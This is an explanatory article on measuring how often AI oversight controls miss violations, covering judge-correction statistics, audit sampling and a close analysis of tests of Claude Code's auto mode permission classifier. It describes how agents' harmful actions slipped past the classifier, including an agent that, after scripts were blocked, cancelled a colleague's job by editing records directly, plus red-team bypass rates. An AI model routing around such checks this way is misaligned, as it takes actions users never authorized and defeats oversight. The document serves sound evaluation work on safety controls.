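*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when a judge's accuracy differs between two groups, correcting both with the same error rates can make the comparison worse. In one example, a judge graded answers to biology questions from two language models. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with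 a 95% interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

An airline that compares two versions of its control, or the same control on two agents, could make this mistake. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each group, along with the difference between groups. A large difference is a reason not to share the correction, but sharing it can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the judge's accuracy differed less between the models, and the difference could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were practically equal.

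### Block rates and disagreements are not error rates

A company's routine logs contain figures that are easier to obtain than error rates. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that Uber uses on customer-facing agents. A language model reads each user request and agent response, and blocks anything outside the agent's intended function. Uber monitors how often the control blocks. Before adopting a new policy, Uber also runs it in the background and records where its decisions differ from the active policy's. Pal and colleagues use these figures to choose cases to investigate, and say that the figures don't estimate false-positive or false-negative rates.

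In the airline example, the control's block rate of 0.48% doesn't measure how many violations it missed. The rate would be the same if the control had stopped 480 legitimate actions and missed all 100 violations. Disagreement between two policies doesn't measure misses either, because the policies agree when both allow a forbidden cancellation.

To estimate error rates, Pal and colleagues ask a stronger judge to label production traffic without seeing the control's decision. An independent adjudicator then reviews the cases where the judge and the control disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree. The sample of agreements is essential because the judge can miss the same violations as the control. When the airline's judge recognises only 30% of the 20 violations that the control missed, the other 14 are among the agreements.

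Correcting for the adjudicator's mistakes cannot settle an unclear definition of what the control should block, either. Pal and colleagues also tested messages that combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one, and the control blocked 92.2% of them. With the same control decisions, the overall false-block rate was 3.6% if they labeled these messages as ones to block and 17.1% if they labeled them as ones to allow.

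### Designing an audit

People can remove the judge's false flags by checking every flag. This would solve the specificity problem and require reviewing only about 1,000 flags instead of 100,000 actions. But it wouldn't reveal violations the judge didn't flag. With the shared errors described above, reviewers who checked every flag would confirm six violations that the control missed and 72 that it stopped, for a miss rate of 7.7%. Reviewing only the 480 blocked actions would reveal none of the control's misses.

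An audit therefore has to include a random sample of actions that both the control and the judge cleared. Since most of these are harmless, the airline can review a larger share of the risky ones, such as refunds and messages to outside addresses. It then multiplies the violations found in each group by the group's size divided by the number reviewed. Here is one possible result, again with shared errors:

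| Group | Actions | Reviewed | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 480 | 480 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Allowed, flagged by the judge | 1,001 | 1,001 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Allowed, unflagged, high-risk | 8,000 | 2,000 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Allowed, unflagged, other | 90,519 | 2,000 | 0 | about 45 | 0 |

The estimated miss rate is 18 / 98, or about 18%. Without the weights it would be lower, at 9 / 89 or about 10%, because the audit reviewed every blocked action but only some of the allowed ones.

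The estimate can be valid even if the judge's flags and the airline's idea of risk are inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's answers by the model's stated confidence, and its estimates are valid because it samples randomly within each group and weights the results by group size. Groups that don't separate correct answers from errors well make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Every action must still have some chance of selection, because weighting can't account for violations among low-risk actions if the airline never samples them.

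Oversampling likely errors reduces the number of labels needed when the risk score is informative. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divided cases into groups, oversampled those in each group that seemed likely to be errors, and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. With 100 labels for a handwritten-digit classifier with an error rate of about 1%, random sampling had nine times the mean squared error of their method. The gain was much smaller on most of their other datasets. On one dataset, oversampling by score without first dividing the cases into groups did slightly worse than random sampling.

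Large weights are the main danger. Suppose two of the airline's missed violations are among the 90,519 low-risk actions. If the sample included one of them, it would count as 45 violations and raise the estimated miss rate from 18% to 44%. A reviewer who mistook a legitimate action for a violation would have the same effect. If reviewers make this mistake on one legitimate action in 1,000, they will wrongly report about two of the actions sampled from this group, which would add about 90 nonexistent misses. A second reviewer should therefore check every violation reported in a heavily weighted group.

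### When reviewers find nothing

The zero in the last row of the audit doesn't mean that the group contains no violations. If violations occur at rate p, the chance that n random reviews find none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore approximately

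p = 3 / n

By the rule of three, 2,000 clean reviews give an upper bound of 0.15%, or about 136 violations among the 90,519 low-risk actions. If there were that many, and the estimates for the other groups were right, the control's miss rate would be about 66%.

To show from clean reviews alone that the miss rate is no higher than about 20%, the airline would need to review 15,000 randomly chosen allowed actions and find no violations. That result would put an upper bound of 0.02% on the share of allowed actions that are violations, or about 20 of the airline's 99,520. The control actually missed 20, so the airline would expect to find three violations in 15,000 reviews.

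The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every violation. If they recognise 80%, the bound becomes 3 / (0.8 × n), or 0.025% after 15,000 reviews. The rule also assumes that cases are independent, so 15,000 actions from a few hundred runs would provide less evidence than 15,000 independent actions.

The same arithmetic applies to confirmed violations. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's control wrongly allows fewer than 2% of violations in production. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need at least 150 confirmed violations, all of which the control had stopped.

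*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in tests of rare model failures, where 2,000 runs per model typically produced none. Such a result can't show how rare the failures are, or whether further training made them rarer. Estimating a rate takes even more reviews than bounding it. For a standard error of a quarter of the true rate, the airline would need to find about 16 missed violations, which would mean reviewing about 80,000 actions drawn at random from a longer stream of similar ones.

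### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator can measure how far the judge's total is off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, combine a small random sample of trusted labels with a model's predictions for a much larger set. To estimate a rate, their method works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of cases, and the judge labels both the sample and the remaining cases.
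2. The evaluator subtracts the people's violation rate in the sample from the judge's. This difference is called the rectifier.
3. The evaluator subtracts the rectifier from the judge's violation rate on the remaining cases.

Suppose reviewers label 10,000 of the airline's allowed actions and find two violations, while the judge (with its original 90% sensitivity) flags 102. The rectifier is (102 − 2) / 10,000, or 1%. The judge flags 911 of the other 89,520 allowed actions, or 1.018%. Subtracting the rectifier gives a corrected rate of about 0.018%, or about 18 missed violations.

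The method makes no assumption about how the judge errs, so errors the judge shares with the control don't bias the result, but it requires the labeled sample to be random. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found in simulations that the method's confidence intervals were valid, while intervals computed by treating predictions as real data were not.

Prediction-powered inference can require far fewer human labels when the outcome is common. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with a model's predictions, and 449 without them, to show that more than 20% of galaxies in a collection had spiral arms.

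When violations are rare, the judge's false flags can make the estimate worse. If the airline's sample had contained ten more false flags, which is within ordinary chance variation, the estimated number of missed violations would have been −93.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with Rogan–Gladen and with a variant called PPI++. PPI++ starts from the human labels and adjusts them by a fraction of what the judge's verdicts suggest, choosing the fraction that minimises the variance. Their formulas, together with the standard one for stratified samples, give the following errors for the airline's 20 missed violations. Each row uses 10,000 human reviews of allowed actions and assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes:

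| Use of the reviews | Standard error (missed violations) |
|---|---|
| Estimate specificity from a random sample and apply Rogan–Gladen, with sensitivity known | 117 |
| Apply prediction-powered inference to a random sample | 105 |
| Apply PPI++ to a random sample | 14 |
| Count the violations in a random sample and ignore the judge | 14 |
| Check all 1,013 flags and a random sample of unflagged actions | 5 |

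PPI++ does no better than ignoring the judge because the best fraction is only about 0.02. The judge is far more useful for deciding which actions people should review than for correcting a total. But that advantage depends on the judge's sensitivity. If it detects only 30% of missed violations, the standard error in the last row rises from 5 to about 12.

According to a condition derived by Lee and colleagues, if the judge had 90% sensitivity, its specificity would have to exceed about 99.986% for Rogan–Gladen to give a more precise estimate than the same number of random human reviews. Judges can fail the condition even when outcomes are more common. None of the seven judges met it when Lee and colleagues tested them on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of user preferences, although GPT-4.1 mini met it on another benchmark.

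An important advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that its validation sample can contain a different share of violations from the live traffic. An airline could estimate the judge's error rates on a set in which half the cases are planted violations, provided the judge errs on those as often as on real ones. Lee and colleagues show that using such a set for ordinary prediction-powered inference would bias the result, because the rectifier depends on how common violations are. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a variant for this situation.

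### What to report

Fiedler advises evaluators to state whether and how they corrected the judge's verdicts, to publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and to say which sources of uncertainty the final interval covers. If the judge performs poorly, or performs differently across the groups being compared, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the method with the most favourable result.

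For the audit above, the airline could report that its control stopped 80 confirmed violations, missed an estimated 18, and blocked 400 legitimate actions, for a false-block rate of 0.4%. It would also have to disclose that reviewers sampled only 2,000 of the 90,519 low-risk actions, and that the miss rate could be as high as 66%.

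## Why did tests of one deployed control give different miss rates?

Auto mode, a control in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, decides whether the agent's proposed actions may run without the user's approval. In tests in 2026, its miss rate ranged from about 6% to 81%. Two of the figures come from March tests described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026; a different team from Jia and colleagues) reported an independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Anthropic reported a further test in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

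| Test | Violations | Source of the labels | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March, synthetic data theft | 1,000 | Anthropic generated each case as a violation | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August, planted commands | 1,053 | The researchers chose dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March, real overeager actions | 52 | Employees denied the action, or someone flagged it later | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April, ambiguous requests | 142 | Claude Opus applied lists of authorized targets | 81% |

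### What auto mode checks

Auto mode treats three kinds of action differently:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing down routine coding, and users can review these edits through version control.
- Almost everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

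The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March). It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's tests, the second step cut the rate of false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. This also leaves out evidence that the classifier may need. If a user asks to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent found that job in a list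 or made it up.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. Auto mode hands the decision back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Who labeled the cases in March?

To measure false blocks, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and reported a rate of 0.4%, or about 40 calls. It did not report who decided that these calls were benign. If it assumed that all of them were, then 0.4% is the rate of all blocks, and the false-block rate would be slightly lower if some of the 40 blocks were correct. Anthropic's employees may also use Claude Code differently from its customers.

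The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. A miss rate of 17% is about nine of the 52, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. This interval is approximate because Anthropic may have averaged several runs, since the first-stage rate of 6.6% doesn't correspond to any whole number of cases out of 52.

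The interval also doesn't cover errors in how Anthropic chose the cases. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so employees probably approved some overeager actions without noticing. Those actions could enter the test only if someone caught them later. If the classifier also tends to miss violations that are hard to notice, its true miss rate is higher than 17%. Anthropic had also used its set of overeager actions to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier receives, so the miss rate may be higher on new cases.

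In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as enough. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's history. These errors concern authorization, which Ji and colleagues set out to test.

No reviewer had to label the 1,000 data-theft cases, because Anthropic had generated them as violations. They included attempts to send sensitive data to outside addresses and to publish code in untrusted places. The 5.7% miss rate has a narrow interval, roughly 4% to 7%, because there were so many cases. But it applies only to data theft, where the command often reveals the problem, so it is poor evidence of how well the control judges whether "clean up the PR" authorized a force-push.

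### A test of ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work, such as cancelling old computing jobs and deleting old branches (separate lines of work on a project's code). They varied how specific each request was, how many items it covered and how serious a mistake would be. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task once in an isolated environment.

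Each request came with a list of the items the agent was allowed to change and a list of those it had to leave alone. If the user asked to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent was allowed to cancel the user's job but not a colleague's job for the same ticket. Claude Opus received these lists and the full conversation, and labeled each of the 253 actions that could change something.

By these labels, auto mode missed 115 of 142 violations, or 81.0%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 87%. It also blocked 22 of 111 legitimate actions, or 19.8%. The results varied widely between tasks:

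| Task | Violations | Missed by the classifier | Missed because the classifier never received them | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 29 | 49 | 93% |
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 15 | 2 | 53% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 | 0 | 77% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Total | 142 | 64 | 51 | 81% |

### How much did coverage matter?

Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. The environment's records of jobs and stored files were kept in project files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the record directly.

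Among the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 64 of 91 violations (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 legitimate actions (31.9%). Leaving out the file edits therefore lowers the miss rate from 81% to 70.3%. A user who wants to know how many violations auto mode lets through needs the 81% figure, while a developer who wants to improve the classifier needs the 70.3%.

According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode's exemption for file edits doesn't cover certain protected paths. Users can also write rules that forbid an action or require approval for it, and these rules apply before the classifier. A company that keeps important records in project files could add a rule for them, but an agent might still change the same files through a script.

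### How much did the choice of cases matter?

Deleting stored files accounted for 84 of the 142 violations. Without that task, the overall miss rate would have been 64% (37 of 58). The mix of tasks therefore changed the miss rate even though the control and the labelling method stayed the same. Ji and colleagues also found that auto mode missed 88.1% of violations in low-impact settings and 74.7% in high-impact ones. It blocked 34.8% of legitimate actions in high-impact settings, compared with 9.2% in low-impact ones.

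All the requests were deliberately ambiguous, and the environment had authorized and forbidden items side by side under similar names. Ji and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their rate directly with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work.

The agent's behaviour can also affect which cases a control is tested on. *Ajar* (2026) compares several defences on the same proposed tool calls, but it could score auto mode only on calls that the agent's model issued, so auto mode's results cover fewer cases than those of the other defences. If a model refuses to issue the most blatant violations, the violations that reach the control will be harder to catch, and the control's miss rate may rise even as the whole system becomes safer.

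### What counted as authorized?

Ji and colleagues describe their lists as a mechanical application of each request's wording, but some of the lists' rulings are debatable. In a quarter of the job-cancellation requests, the user asked to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets and didn't use the word "my". The user's colleague Sam had a stale job in that range. The lists made Sam's job off limits, though a reader could reasonably think the request covered it.

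In other respects, Anthropic's rule for its classifier is stricter than the lists. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them. Under the lists, deleting the user's own matching branches was legitimate. Some of the 22 false blocks may therefore have been correct by Anthropic's standard, and some of the actions that auto mode was right to allow under the lists may have been misses. Changing the definition could raise or lower the miss rate.

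### How much did the labels matter?

A person checked 50 of Claude Opus's labels and agreed with 44, for a kappa of 0.82. Ji and colleagues calculated that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. But the six came from a sample of 50, and at the same rate about 30 of the labels for all 253 actions would be in dispute. The six disputes all concerned file edits. If the others did too, and all of them changed the result in the same direction, the miss rate would be about 76% or 84%, so label errors of this size can't explain the gap between 81% and 17%.

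They can, however, change which part of auto mode appears to be at fault. Ji and colleagues published the verdict on every action, so readers can check what the judge counted. Of the 17 missed violations in job cancellation, 11 were only entries in a log of operations, and another was a trial run that printed "Would cancel" without saving any change. The judge also labeled as safe at least nine edits to the records of jobs the agent was supposed to leave alone.

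One run shows how this happened. The classifier blocked two scripts that would have cancelled Sam's job along with others. The agent then edited the job records one at a time, including Sam's, and the judge labeled that edit safe. When the agent used a shell command to record the cancellations in the log, the judge labeled this entry a missed violation. The run does contain a miss, but under these labels the cancellation of Sam's job counts as the classifier's error, even though it happened through a file edit that the classifier never received.

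Counting only attempts to change job records gives a different picture of this task:

| | Published labels | Attempts to change job records |
|---|---|---|
| Violations blocked | 15 | 6 |
| Missed by the classifier | 15 | 5 |
| Missed because the classifier never received them | 2 | At least 9 |
| Overall miss rate | 53% | At least 70% |

The classifier's own miss rate on this task falls from 50% to 45%, but the overall miss rate rises because more of the violations bypassed the classifier. A state check comparing the job records before and after each action would probably have prevented the confusion between a cancellation and a log entry about it.

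### What can't be separated?

The effect of coverage is the easiest to isolate, because Ji and colleagues reported which actions reached the classifier. Counting only those actions still leaves a gap between their miss rate of 70.3% and Anthropic's 17%. Chance can't explain this gap, because the top of the confidence interval for Anthropic's 52 cases is only about 30%.

The two tests differed in their cases, their definition of a violation and the source of their labels. Anthropic collected real-session actions that people had objected to, while Ji and colleagues wrote ambiguous requests and had a model label violations using lists of rules. Nobody has applied those rules to Anthropic's 52 actions, or asked employees whether they would have objected to the 91 violations that reached the classifier, so the published data can't show how much of the remaining gap each difference caused. An evaluator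 could find out by having the same reviewers label both sets under both definitions, then running one version of the classifier on all the cases.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating another factor, the information the control receives. They gave an agent 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a control that receives only the request and the command can't distinguish the two versions.

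| Check on the agent's commands | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode's own classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| A check that receives the command's effects | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The last check runs each command in a sandbox and reports its effects to a model, which decides whether to keep the changes. Wu and colleagues used the same agent and approving model in both versions, so the extra information probably explains most of the improvement. However, they ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with an agent from another developer. The figures therefore don't measure the control that Anthropic's customers use.

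On a separate benchmark of 682 coding tasks, Wu and colleagues found that 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval step. The 14.8% is a share of all tasks, including those in which the agent never attempted anything harmful, so it isn't a miss rate and can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%.

### The comparison with manual approval

Before making auto mode the default for several of its plans in August, Anthropic compared it with the approval prompts it would replace. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

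Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. Its published totals imply the following results:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Nobody had to judge the cases afterwards, because the researchers had deliberately chosen dangerous commands. The labels are therefore much harder to dispute than labels for ambiguous requests, but this choice also removes the difficulty that caused most of the misses Anthropic had examined in March. The study is good evidence that auto mode catches obviously dangerous commands that people approve, but much weaker evidence about actions whose legitimacy depends on what the user meant.

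Anthropic did not report a false-block rate for either side of the comparison, or how many different commands it used. If it repeated a small number of commands, auto mode's 1,053 verdicts would provide less evidence than verdicts on 1,053 different commands, because the classifier would tend to give the same answer each time a command was repeated.

The testers were approving actions while working on a task rather than adjudicating them, and they had not been told to look for dangerous commands. They worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would not damage their own projects. The 13.6% figure is still relevant to everyday use, where Anthropic found that people approve 97% of permission prompts.

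The study also adds to the limited evidence on reviewer fatigue. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is a plausible cause, but Anthropic did not report whether it randomized when the planted command appeared, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

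Anthropic sells the product, designed the comparison and published the result to support a change to the product. It helps that the vendor was involved in recording the testers' decisions, but an outside team would need the commands and the individual results to check the findings.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Because these figures cover only flagged sessions, auto mode's percentage would be lower if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in that mode, even if it prevented no harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may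 have been doing different work. Anthropic didn't report the number of sessions or any human check of the model's grades.

Anthropic reported results from outside red-team tests of auto mode. Apollo Research's attacks got past it 12% of the time before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts succeeded.

Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier more information about code repositories and added explicit rules about sharing data. These changes make it harder to compare results over time. The miss rate was lower in August (11%) than in March (17%), but the August cases were different and much more obvious. To show that auto mode had improved, Anthropic would have to run the old and new versions on the same cases.
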